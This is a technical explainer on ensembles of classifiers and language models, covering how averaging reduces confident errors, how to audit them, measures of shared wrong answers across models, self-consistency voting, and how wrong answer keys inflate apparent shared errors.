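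An identity in *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) splits the gain into one contribution per member. Let $u_m$ be the relative difference between member $m$'s true-class probability and the mean, so that $-0.5$ means half the mean. Then

$$\text{gain}=\frac1M\sum_m\big[u_m-\ln(1+u_m)\big]$$

The bracket is never negative, and for small differences it is about $u_m^2/2$. In an ensemble of three, no member's probability can be more than three times the mean, so the bracket is at most 0.90 for a member above the mean, but it has no upper limit for a member below the mean. On input 6 of the running example, C's confident error accounts for 94% of the gain.

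### The ten inputs scored by log loss and by accuracy

The table compares the members' average with probability averaging on each input. The gains come from unrounded losses.

| Input | True-class probabilities (A, B, C) | Log loss: members' average | Log loss: ensemble | Gain in log loss | Error: members' average | Error: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
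| 6 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.90 | 3.11 | 1.18 | 1.92 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0 |

Over all ten inputs, averaging lowers the mean log loss from 1.13 to 0.83. Inputs 6 and 8 account for more than 99% of that improvement, and also for 93% of the improvement in the Brier score. Input 7 accounts for more than half of the ensemble's remaining log loss, because all the members agree on the wrong answer there.

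The gains in accuracy fall on different inputs. Input 8 gains the most in log loss, but the ensemble still mislabels it, so the ensemble's accuracy there is lower than its average member's. Every member mislabels input 9, but the ensemble labels it correctly with no gain in log loss. Inputs 6 and 10 contribute equally to accuracy, although the gain in log loss is about 100 times as large on input 6. This happens because the ensemble's log loss depends only on the average probability of the true class, while its accuracy depends on whether that average is higher than the average for every other class.

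The gain on input 8 matters if someone uses the probabilities, even though the label is still wrong. A and B each gave the wrong class a probability of 0.98, and the ensemble gives it 0.67. A system that sends every prediction with confidence below 0.9 to a person would catch this error, but it would miss the one on input 7, where the ensemble's confidence is still 0.98.

Averaging also limits the damage from the worst errors. The mean probability of the true class is at least $1/M$ of the highest probability any member gives it, so the ensemble's log loss on any input exceeds the best member's loss on that input by at most $\ln M$, which is 1.10 for three members. If A and B had each given the true class on input 8 a probability of one in a million, their losses would have tripled to 13.8, but the ensemble's would have risen only from 1.18 to 1.20.

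### How much dissent overturns a confident error

To change the label, the other members have to outweigh the error. Call a member's probability for the true class minus its probability for the wrong class b its *lead*. A confident error like C's on input 6 has a lead of $0.01-0.98=-0.97$. The averaged prediction ranks the true class above b if the leads add up to more than zero. With $k$ such errors among $M$ members, each of the others therefore needs a lead $s$ that satisfies

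$$(M-k)\,s>0.97\,k$$

How much probability this requires depends on where the other members put the rest. In the worst case, they put all of it on b. The last column of the next table assumes they spread it evenly over the three wrong classes.

| Members | Confident errors | Lead each other member needs | True-class probability needed, rest on b | True-class probability needed, rest spread evenly |
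|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.94 | impossible | impossible |
| 4 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Only the share of members that are wrong matters, so two errors among ten members are as hard to overturn as one among five. In an ensemble of three, A and B easily overturn C's error on input 6 because each has a lead of 0.85. Under a majority vote, A and B would only have needed to choose the true class.

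When any two members meet the 0.9 threshold on the same wrong class, a third cannot overturn them. Each of the two has a lead of −0.8 or worse, which adds up to −1.6 or worse, and the third member's lead can't exceed 1. A third member can overturn the other two only when they are less confident. For example, C's lead of 0.85 on input 8 would have been enough if the other two had each given the wrong class 0.60 and the true class 0.20.

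It also helps if the wrong members predict different classes. Suppose A puts 0.98 on class b and B puts 0.98 on class c, each with 0.01 on the true class. C then needs to put at least 0.965 more on the true class than on either b or c. Its actual 0.90 on the true class would still fall short, but 0.98 would be enough.

### What changes when the ensemble averages logits

Averaging logits gives the true class a probability of 0.55 on input 6 and 0.11 on input 8, compared with 0.60 and 0.31 for probability averaging. The gain in log loss is 1.01 on input 6 and only 0.85 on input 8. Input 9 gains 0.08, compared with nothing under probability averaging. The total gain over the ten inputs is 1.95, compared with 3.03 for probability averaging.

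Logit averaging also changes the thresholds, because it multiplies the members' odds, while probability averaging adds their leads. On input 6, C's odds are 98 to 1 in favour of the wrong class. To outweigh C, A and B each need odds of at least $\sqrt{98}$, or about 10 to 1, in favour of the true class, and they have 18 to 1. A single dissenter would need odds of $98^2$, or about 9,600 to 1, to overturn two errors like C's, which is a true-class probability of roughly 0.9999. Under probability averaging, a single dissenter could not overturn them at any level of confidence.

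An extreme member can do just as much harm when it is wrong. If C gave the true class a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01 on input 6, and moved the difference to class b, logit averaging would lower the true class from 0.55 to 0.21 and predict b. Probability averaging would keep the true class at 0.60.

Bernardino and Aparicio give a two-class example in which averaging probabilities and averaging logits choose different labels. Three members have logits of 3, 3 and −7, so two of them give the first class a probability of 0.95 and the third gives it 0.001. The mean probability is 0.64, which favours the first class. The mean logit is −0.33, which corresponds to a probability of 0.42 and favours the second. Probability averaging gives the correct label if the third member is confidently wrong, and logit averaging does if the other two are. Which rule handles confident errors better therefore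 depends on whether the most extreme members tend to be right, which can only be determined with labelled data.

### Equal disagreement rates with unequal value

Two invented ensembles, P and Q, each have three members and are tested on 100 inputs. On 90 inputs, every member gives the true class a probability of 0.98. On the other ten, two members are right and one is wrong. These ten are close calls in P, like input 10, while in Q the wrong member is confident, as on input 6.

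| | Ensemble P | Ensemble Q |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Members' average error rate | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Ensemble's error rate | 0% | 0% |
| Members' average log loss | 0.089 | 0.179 |
| Ensemble's log loss | 0.087 | 0.069 |
| Gain in log loss | 0.001 | 0.110 |

Q gains about 100 times as much in log loss as P, although the two ensembles look equivalent from their predicted labels alone. Q's members have twice the average log loss of P's, but Q is the better ensemble because whenever one member is confidently wrong, the other two outweigh it.

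Suppose Q's ten disputed inputs looked like input 8, with two members confidently wrong and one right. The disagreement rate would still be 6.7%, and the gain in log loss would rise to 0.192. But the ensemble would get all ten inputs wrong, which is bad diversity in Brown and Kuncheva's sense. Jensen-Shannon disagreement clearly separates P from Q (0.01 and 0.49 per disputed input). It hardly separates the two versions of Q (0.49 and 0.51), because it doesn't use the correct label.

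Disagreement can also be worthless because the dissenting model is wrong too. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) therefore separately count the cases where two models disagree and both are wrong.

### Auditing an ensemble's confident errors

A disagreement rate doesn't show whether an ensemble is more like P or Q, but an audit on labelled data can. The audit requires only each member's stored probabilities.

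1. Set aside labelled inputs that played no part in training or calibration. If the members will be calibrated in use, calibrate them before the audit, since temperature scaling changes which errors count as confident.
2. Pick one member as the *sorting member* and fix a confidence threshold, such as 0.9, before looking at the results. Divide the inputs into four groups according to whether this member is confident and whether it is right.
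3. In each group, count how often each of the other members predicts a different label. Record whether that label is correct or just another wrong one.
4. Average the other members' probabilities and compute their gain over their own average loss in each group. Also count how many labels the average gets right.
5. Repeat with every member as the sorting member.

With A as the sorting member, the running example gives these results:

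| A's prediction | Inputs | Inputs where B or C dissents | Inputs where a dissenter is right | Mean gain in log loss from averaging B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | 1–6 | 1 of 6 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Right, unsure | 10 | 1 of 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Wrong, unsure | 9 | 1 of 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, confident | 7, 8 | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0.78 |

The gain of 0.26 in the first row comes entirely from input 6, where A is right and C is confidently wrong. This is why each member needs a turn as the sorting member. Multiplying each group's mean gain by its share of the inputs gives its contribution to the total gain of 0.31. A group with a large mean gain but very few inputs may contribute little.

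The groups where the sorting member is right belong in the report as well, because disagreement there can pull the average away from the correct answer. This may happen often. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, found that when training encouraged diversity, the most diverse predictions were mostly on inputs that an ordinary ensemble already got right.

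#### Why the sorting member stays out of the average

Comparing A with the full ensemble only on inputs where A is confidently wrong is simpler, but it overstates the benefit of ensembling. A is confidently wrong on inputs 7 and 8, where the average log loss is 4.61 for A, 2.89 for the ensemble and 2.36 for C, so the ensemble looks much better than A, and C looks better still. On inputs 6 and 7, where C is confidently wrong, the result is reversed, with a loss of 4.61 for C and 2.36 for A.

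Chance in training partly determines which inputs a network gets badly wrong. A second network trained in the same way will therefore do better, on average, on the inputs that the first one predicted worst, even if it is no better overall. The same is true of the full ensemble. Leaving out the member used to sort the inputs removes this bias, because chance in its training then affects which inputs are in a group but not the predictions used to measure the gain.

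The audit then measures an ensemble with one fewer member, which can be avoided by training an extra network and using it only for sorting. The simpler comparison still correctly describes what happened to A's errors on this test set, but it does not estimate how much ensembling improves on a single new network.

#### Error bars for small groups

Accurate members make few confident errors, so it is hard to estimate precisely how often another member gets those inputs right. A member that is 95% accurate on 2,000 inputs makes 100 errors, and perhaps 20 of them are confident. If another member is right on 12 of those 20, the estimated repair rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. With 200 confident errors and the same rate, the interval would be about 53% to 67%.

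The mean gain can be even less certain because extreme probabilities affect it so strongly. Changing C's true-class probability on input 6 from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the gain from 1.10 to 2.63, although C is wrong either way. In a group of 20, a few such predictions can determine the mean. The Brier score has an upper limit, so also reporting the gain in the Brier score shows whether this has happened.

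The bootstrap that Klein and colleagues recommend for error consistency also works here, as long as each draw keeps an input's results from all sorting members together. Resampling inputs estimates the uncertainty about one ensemble. A claim about the training procedure also requires several separately trained ensembles, since another set of networks would make different mistakes.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is a useful template for this part of the audit, although the study is about repeated answers from language models. Students in a graduate course, whom Ding calls runners, each drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 family. Many questions went to more than one runner. Ding called a result confidently wrong if at least 80% of the 50 answers matched and at most 30% were correct.

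GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for at least one runner on 50% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. On 28%, it was confidently wrong for every runner who tried the question. So a single run would have included many confident errors that another run didn't reproduce. The 28% probably overestimates permanent errors, because each question had only about 2.5 runners on average. Ding computed confidence intervals by resampling the runners and then each runner's questions, and checked the main results by resampling questions instead.

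Ding also found that a few questions seemed ambiguous or had the wrong answer listed as correct. The same problem can affect any audit of confident errors. When several good models confidently reject a label, the label may be wrong, so these inputs are worth checking by hand before counting them as failures.

### What published measurements show

Few measurements of this kind seem to have been published. Studies usually report disagreement and gains for a whole test set, and even the closest each omit part of such an audit.

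Bober-Irizar, Husain and colleagues (2017), in *Cultivating DNN Diversity for Large Scale Video Labelling*, studied extreme errors by networks that assigned topic labels to YouTube videos, which can each have several labels. They called a prediction extremely wrong if it gave an absent label a probability of at least 0.9 or a correct label a probability of at most 0.1. As they added networks to an ensemble, there were fewer examples that every network got extremely wrong and more that at least one did.

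Both trends could only have gone in those directions, because adding a network can't enlarge the set of errors that all networks share or shrink the set that at least one network makes. But the steady decrease in shared errors is still informative, because it shows that the networks did not all fail on the same examples.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues also tracked about 42,000 extreme errors of a six-network ensemble after adding five more networks, and many became less severe. The formulas predict this improvement, but its size is hard to judge. They chose those examples by the first ensemble's errors, so some improvement would be likely even without any special benefit from the new networks. The comparison also leaves out good predictions that became worse. The ensemble's overall score improved, so the gains probably outweighed the losses.

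In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied inputs that exactly one of two image classifiers gets right. They paired a standard ImageNet classifier with other models, calibrated each model, and then measured the *conversion rate*, the share of these inputs that the ensemble gets right. The more the training methods differed, the more of these inputs there were, and the higher the conversion rate was. In the best case, two models with accuracies of 76.5% and 75.5% reached 83.4% together.

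Confidence helps explain the difference. When one model was trained on a very different dataset, each model tended to be more confident than the other on the inputs that it alone got right. With retrained copies of the same network, neither model seemed clearly more confident than the other. A deep ensemble usually consists of retrained copies, so a member that correctly disagrees with the others may often not be confident enough to change the ensemble's label. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues did not report conversion rates for confident errors separately, which would be the most direct test.

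Related work on language models examines whether a second model's disagreement can reveal confident errors without labels. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues that a model's own uncertainty can't do this, because a confident model has low entropy whether it is right or wrong. The paper instead proposes running the answer through a second model and measuring how improbable the answer is under that model.

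*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) comes closest to testing the idea on confident errors alone. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues used five fairly small language models from different developers on ten tasks, including answering questions, translating and summarising. For each model, they measured how much its repeated answers varied, and how much further those answers were in meaning from the other models' answers than from each other. They then selected the 5% of cases in which a model's answers varied least. Within this group, the other models disagreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. The difference shrank as a model's own answers grew more varied.

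This result doesn't make disagreement a good way to rank errors in general. In the same study, ranking answers by cross-model disagreement alone gave worse results on seven of the ten tasks than ranking them by how much the model's own answers varied. Adding the two scores gave the best results on all ten. Disagreement alone also ranked errors poorly in simulations by Bernardino and Aparicio.

Hamidieh and colleagues found that cross-model disagreement works best when a question has essentially one right answer. It did badly on summarising, where two models can disagree because they have written different but equally valid summaries.

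## When members are confidently wrong together

On input 7 of the running example, all three members confidently choose the same wrong class, so there is no disagreement, no gain from averaging and no warning. None of the combining rules can correct such an error. If every member ranks class b first, b also gets the most votes, the highest mean probability and the highest mean logit. Temperature scaling doesn't change each member's ranking, so it can't correct the error either.

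On input 9, by contrast, the members' wrong labels differ, and averaging recovers the true class. A measure of shared error therefore has to record *which* wrong labels the members predict.

### Measuring agreement on wrong labels

The most direct measure is error agreement, which is how often two members predict the same label on the inputs they both get wrong. A and B are both wrong on inputs 7, 8 and 9 and predict the same label on 7 and 8, so their error agreement is 2/3. A and C are both wrong on inputs 7 and 9 and predict the same label only on 7, so theirs is 1/2. The error agreement of B and C is also 1/2.

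Error agreement doesn't show how common shared errors are. Two members that are both wrong on a single input, with the same label, score 1. Hepburn and colleagues instead count over all inputs and all pairs of members. Average wrong agreement (WA) is the share of these comparisons in which both members are wrong with the same label, and average wrong disagreement (WD) is the share in which both are wrong with different labels. The running example has three pairs and ten inputs, so there are 30 comparisons. Four are matching errors and three are differing errors, which gives a WA of 0.13 and a WD of 0.10. Their sum is the mean double fault, 0.23, and error agreement pooled over all pairs is

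$$\frac{\mathrm{WA}}{\mathrm{WA}+\mathrm{WD}}=\frac{4}{7}=0.57$$

None of these counts depends on confidence. To isolate errors like input 7, one can count a match only if both members give the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9. All four matches in the running example meet this threshold.

Hepburn and colleagues used WA and WD to compare two kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10. For the first, they trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, each on a different half of the data. The members were several networks whose weights lie on the line between the two trained copies. For the second, they trained each member from different random weights. The error agreement in this table is calculated from their averages.

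| Network | Members | WA | WD | Error agreement | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-22 | same start | 0.197 | 0.045 | 0.81 | 71.2% |
| ResNet-22 | different starts | 0.105 | 0.081 | 0.56 | 77.5% |
| VGG-11 | same start | 0.196 | 0.043 | 0.82 | 71.6% |
| VGG-11 | different starts | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.60 | 77.4% |
| One hidden layer | same start | 0.245 | 0.165 | 0.60 | 50.4% |
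| One hidden layer | different starts | 0.185 | 0.206 | 0.47 | 52.1% |

(The formula for WD in their appendix also gives half weight to comparisons in which only one member is wrong, which contradicts their text and their worked example. With that formula, WA and WD would add up to the members' average error rate, and every ensemble in the table would be less accurate than its average member. The reported values therefore probably follow the text.)

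For the ResNet, WA is almost twice as high with a shared start. This is partly because two members are both wrong more often (on 24% of inputs instead of 19%) and partly because they predict the same label more often when both are wrong. Different starts help, although these figures average only two ensembles per network. Even with different starts, two ResNets that are both wrong predict the same label more than half the time, although nine wrong labels are available.

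### How often would wrong answers match by chance?

The independence rate of Fort and colleagues assumes an even spread of wrong answers, so that two of them match with probability $1/(C-1)$, or 1/3 with four classes. In practice some wrong labels are more tempting than others. Let $q_k$ be the probability that a wrong answer to a particular question is option $k$. Two independent wrong answers then match with probability

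$$\sum_k q_k^2$$

The probability that two members who are both wrong choose the same wrong answer is lowest when all wrong options are equally attractive. If one of three wrong options attracts 80% of the wrong answers and the others 10% each, the probability is $0.64+0.01+0.01=0.66$. Members whose errors are otherwise unrelated would still give the same answer on about two thirds of the inputs they both get wrong.

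The right baseline depends on the purpose. Comparing with an even spread shows how concentrated the wrong answers are, whatever the reason. A baseline that allows for tempting options shows whether two members are more alike than other models facing the same questions. This second baseline can understate the problem if the goal is only to predict how well a vote will work, because members who choose the same wrong answer hurt the vote even when the option would have tempted any model.

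Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a baseline of the second kind. They had 38 language models answer ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair of models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. This rate is the product of two others:

- joint failure, the probability that both are wrong if at least one is
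- error agreement, the probability that they match if both are wrong

For A and B in the running example the product is $1\times 2/3=0.67$, and for A and C it is $2/5\times 1/2=0.20$. The rate expected by chance is

$$\frac{p_ip_j}{p_i+p_j-p_ip_j}\;\bar h$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the two models' error rates, and $\bar h$ is how often wrong answers from two of the *other* 36 models match on the same question. Tieman and Markou then apply the usual correction for chance agreement. Their baseline accounts for tempting options but not for difficulty, since the fraction treats all questions as equally hard. Questions that are hard for every model can therefore still raise a pair's score.

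One study tested whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. It measured how poorly two models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts compress together, after adjusting for the answers' length and mix of characters. Pairs whose answers compressed less well shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the relationship was weak, with an average partial correlation of −0.22. Under a majority vote, ensembles of five models chosen by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other ensembles of similar accuracy. They gave only slightly more right answers, because an ensemble without a majority gave no answer.

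### Shared errors across language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurements of error agreement, using stored answers from two public leaderboards. Helm had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, and HuggingFace had 349 models and 12,032 questions with three to ten options. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if wrong answers were spread evenly across the incorrect options. On HuggingFace, the figures were 42% and 13%. Nearly all pairs were above the baseline, including every pair on HuggingFace.

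A few pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Coming from different companies is therefore poor evidence that two members will fail independently.

Kim and colleagues also ran a regression to see which pairs of models agree most on errors. Having the same developer added 2 percentage points to error agreement on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace, and a shared base architecture added 8 on HuggingFace. More accurate models had higher error agreement after accounting for the developer. On Helm, the regression predicts 60% error agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Goel and colleagues found the same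 trend with accuracy using their own similarity measure.

This could mean that better models are acquiring the same misconceptions. But accurate models also get fewer questions wrong, and the ones they still miss may have one especially tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key. Either would raise error agreement even if the models had not become more alike. A baseline that assumes wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options can't distinguish between these explanations.

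#### What shared errors cost a vote

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. It isn't clear whether this is the share of pairs of failing models that chose the same option or the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If nine of ten failing models choose one option and the tenth chooses another, the first measure is 80% and the second is 90%. The second measure is also automatically 100% whenever only one model fails.

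A majority vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 74.6% for the average model and 90.5% for the best. The vote made 38% fewer errors than the average model, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help because the models fail together. The vote lost to the best model partly because the models were so unequal, with accuracies as low as 57.7%. Shared errors still lowered the vote's accuracy a great deal, since a majority vote among 15 models with the same average accuracy but independent errors would have been right about 98% of the time.

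At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if all 15 had guessed at random among four options, at least one would have been right on $1-0.75^{15}=98.7\%$ of them. The 98.4% figure is therefore almost no evidence for Manrique and colleagues' view that the group "knows" the answer but voting cannot recover it. It would be more informative to report how many models chose the right answer on the questions that the vote got wrong.

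### Repeated answers from one model

A language model usually picks each word at random from its predicted probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The self-consistency technique draws several answers and returns the most common one. This is a vote among members that share all their weights, and it can only correct errors that vary from one answer to the next.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how much they vary with a collision index, which is error agreement for repeated answers to one question. If $n$ answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the index is

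$$\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if six answers are wrong, and four give one value and two give another, the index is $(12+2)/30=0.47$. This is the probability that two of the wrong answers picked at random are the same.

Althoubi used two sizes of the Qwen3 model, which can answer either directly or after writing out a chain of reasoning. Both modes use the same weights, so a difference between them can't come from training data or model size. Each model answered the questions of five benchmarks eight times in each mode. Reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model, and the number of distinct answers over the whole benchmark fell from 542 to 334. (The ten comparisons involve only two sets of weights, so they aren't ten independent confirmations.)

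The models got fewer questions wrong with reasoning, so, as in the comparison of accurate and weak models above, the questions they still missed might have more tempting wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that a model answered wrongly at least twice in each mode. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data, by a median of 0.12, so a different selection of questions doesn't explain the increase in this case.

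More concentrated errors should make voting less useful. A vote can succeed even when most answers are wrong, if the wrong answers are scattered and the right one is the most common. Across eight models, voting gave the right answer on 9.8% of such questions for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reasoning also made such questions rarer. In the Qwen3 comparisons, the share of questions with fewer than half the answers right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors of a single answer for both kinds of model.

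Giving more weight to confident answers did not help. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted votes chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time.

#### The same limit for numerical estimates

When members predict numbers, we can measure a shared error as a distance from the truth. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) studied Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. For each of 529 questions, they collected about 350 answers from each of 15 fairly small models. They expressed each error in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. They then split each error into the model's average error on that question, which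 all its answers share, and the answer's deviation from that average, which averaging can remove.

The shared part made up 91% of the variance in errors for the median model. If $\rho$ is this share, then $N$ answers reduce the mean squared error only as much as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent answers would. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent ones. In the experiment, teams of thirty reduced the typical error of a single answer by a median of just 1.7%. If the answers had been equally inaccurate but not biased in one direction on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

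Using different models helped a little. An ensemble that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average of the ensembles that each used only one of those models, but it was not better than the best of them.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the members of a team read each other's answers and revise their own twice. In teams of five copies of the same model, the spread of the answers fell by 93%, while the variance of the shared part changed by less than 1%. The members agreed far more closely but were not noticeably more accurate, so agreement after discussion is much weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement before it.

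### Can a different model expose the error?

Without labels, a warning on input 7 has to come from outside the ensemble, for example from a model that doesn't share the error.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* tests this with a second language model's surprise at the first one's answer. If the second model gives the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) the probability $p_t$, its surprise is

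$$\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

For a one-token answer, surprise is $1/p_1$, so a probability of 0.05 gives a surprise of 20. The study used seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and measured how well surprise separates wrong answers from right ones. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. In the best case, OLMo's own entropy was no better than chance at identifying its errors (0.50), while the surprise of a similar-sized Qwen model reached 0.90.

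The advantage was much smaller on arithmetic word problems (0.62 against 0.58). On trivia questions without a supporting text, the first model's own entropy was slightly better. The method failed for one pair of almost equally accurate models on trivia questions with a supporting text, where surprise had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, and entropy had 0.85. The paper attributes this to shared gaps in the models' knowledge, which keep the second model's surprise low when the answer is wrong.

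Plain disagreement between the two models' answers did at least as well as surprise. Among pairs whose accuracies differed by more than 5 points, disagreement had a higher average AUROC on all four sets of questions. The difference ranged from negligible on MMLU (0.756 against 0.749) to large on arithmetic (0.90 against 0.62). Measuring disagreement takes more compute, because the second model has to write its own answer instead of just reading one.

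Two features of the study limit what it shows about confident errors. The second model was always at least as accurate as the first, so some of the benefit may come from consulting a better model rather than a different one. The AUROCs also cover all errors, including those where the first model was already unsure. But when Hamidieh and colleagues looked only at the most consistent answers, disagreement was still informative.

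#### How often do different companies' models share confident errors?

In a small follow-up to the study of repeated answers, Ding found opposing evidence by comparing GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA Diamond. Each model's answer was its most common one over repeated attempts.

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Share expected by chance |
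|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The chance figures come from shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions. This preserves any preference for particular option letters, which matters because the models chose option D less often than the others, wherever the right answer was. It doesn't adjust for wrong options whose content makes them tempting. Only the first two of the three results were statistically significant. The models were also confident on these questions. On average, about 85% of GPT-4.1's attempts and 78% of the Claude models' attempts matched the model's most common answer.

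Despite these results, disagreement with a second model may still be a useful sign of error. GPT-4.1 gets about half of such questions wrong, which would be roughly 24 of the 46. Each Claude model therefore repeated about a quarter to two fifths of GPT-4.1's wrong answers and contradicted the rest, so disagreement would flag most of these errors but miss the repeated ones.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much shared errors weaken the evidence from agreement. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, they agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one 1.3% of the time, so an answer that both give is wrong in 2% of cases. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 12% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, as the average pair does on Helm. They then agree on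 the right answer 72% of the time and on a wrong one 7.2% of the time, so an agreed answer is wrong in 9% of cases. That is lower than the 20% error rate of one model alone, but more than four times the rate for independent errors. Disagreement would flag 64% of each model's errors instead of 93%.

It is therefore worth choosing a second model that has low error agreement with the first on labelled questions of the same kind. Shared errors do even more harm when the second model's answers are used as the answer key, because every shared error then counts as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges in this way overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

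Reordering the answer options can also expose some confident errors without a second model. Ding asked GPT-4.1 the same questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. Its most common answer had the same content across all three orders for only 56% of questions. A model can therefore be very consistent about an answer partly because of where it appears in the list.

### When the answer key is wrong

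Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. In Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with the Claude models, all four models contradicted the key on six of the 46 questions. On one of these, every model chose D, but the key listed B.

Wrong answer keys matter more when the models are more accurate. Suppose 2% of the keys are wrong, and two good models both give the true answer to those questions. If the test marks both models wrong on 30% of all questions, bad keys account for one in 15 of their joint errors, but if it marks both wrong on 4%, bad keys account for half. Each bad key also counts as a matching error, because both models give the same true answer. Bad keys alone could therefore explain some of the high error agreement between accurate models.

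A wrong answer key is only one possible reason for models to miss the same question. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten questions in the Colombian law benchmark that the fewest models got right. One had a misprint in an option, which read "thirty percent (10%)". Two depended on a document missing from the prompt, and one on a court ruling too recent for the models to know. Another was ambiguous, and another concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. On two others, the models seem to have made a genuine shared error by choosing a more specific option over one such as "both" or "none".

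Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key by flagging every question on which the models agreed with one another (the middle half of their estimates fell within a range of one order of magnitude) but differed from the key by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. They flagged 29 of the 529 questions, or 5.5%. Only four of the 29 had a value that could be checked independently, and the models were right about all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the typical shared error from 1.41 to 1.34 orders of magnitude, a drop of 5.3%.

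Bad keys therefore explain little of the shared error in that study. The audit would have missed smaller mistakes in the key, and any mistakes on questions where the models disagreed, so the true effect may be somewhat larger. It would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion. But the result doesn't carry over to accurate models on multiple-choice tests. The models in this study came within half an order of magnitude of the key on only 12–34% of questions, so they made many real errors, and bad keys accounted for only a small share of the total.

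Checking only the questions on which the models contradict the key also introduces a bias, because correcting those keys can only raise the models' scores. If the key and the models give the same wrong answer, the test counts it as correct and nobody checks it. In a fairer audit, reviewers who see neither the key nor the models' answers also check a random sample of the questions that the models supposedly got right. The audit then reports error agreement both with and without the questions that the reviewers reject.

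## What happens when members are trained to disagree more

An ensemble can't repair an error that all its members share, so an obvious remedy is to train the members to differ. The usual method trains them together and subtracts a reward for diversity from the training loss:

$$\text{training loss}=\text{members' average loss}-\beta\times\text{diversity}$$

The strength $\beta$ sets the weight on diversity in the training loss. At $\beta=0$ the members train independently, as in an ordinary deep ensemble, and a negative $\beta$ penalises diversity. If the diversity term is the Jensen gap, then at $\beta=1$ the training loss equals the loss of the averaged prediction. Training on this loss is called joint training.

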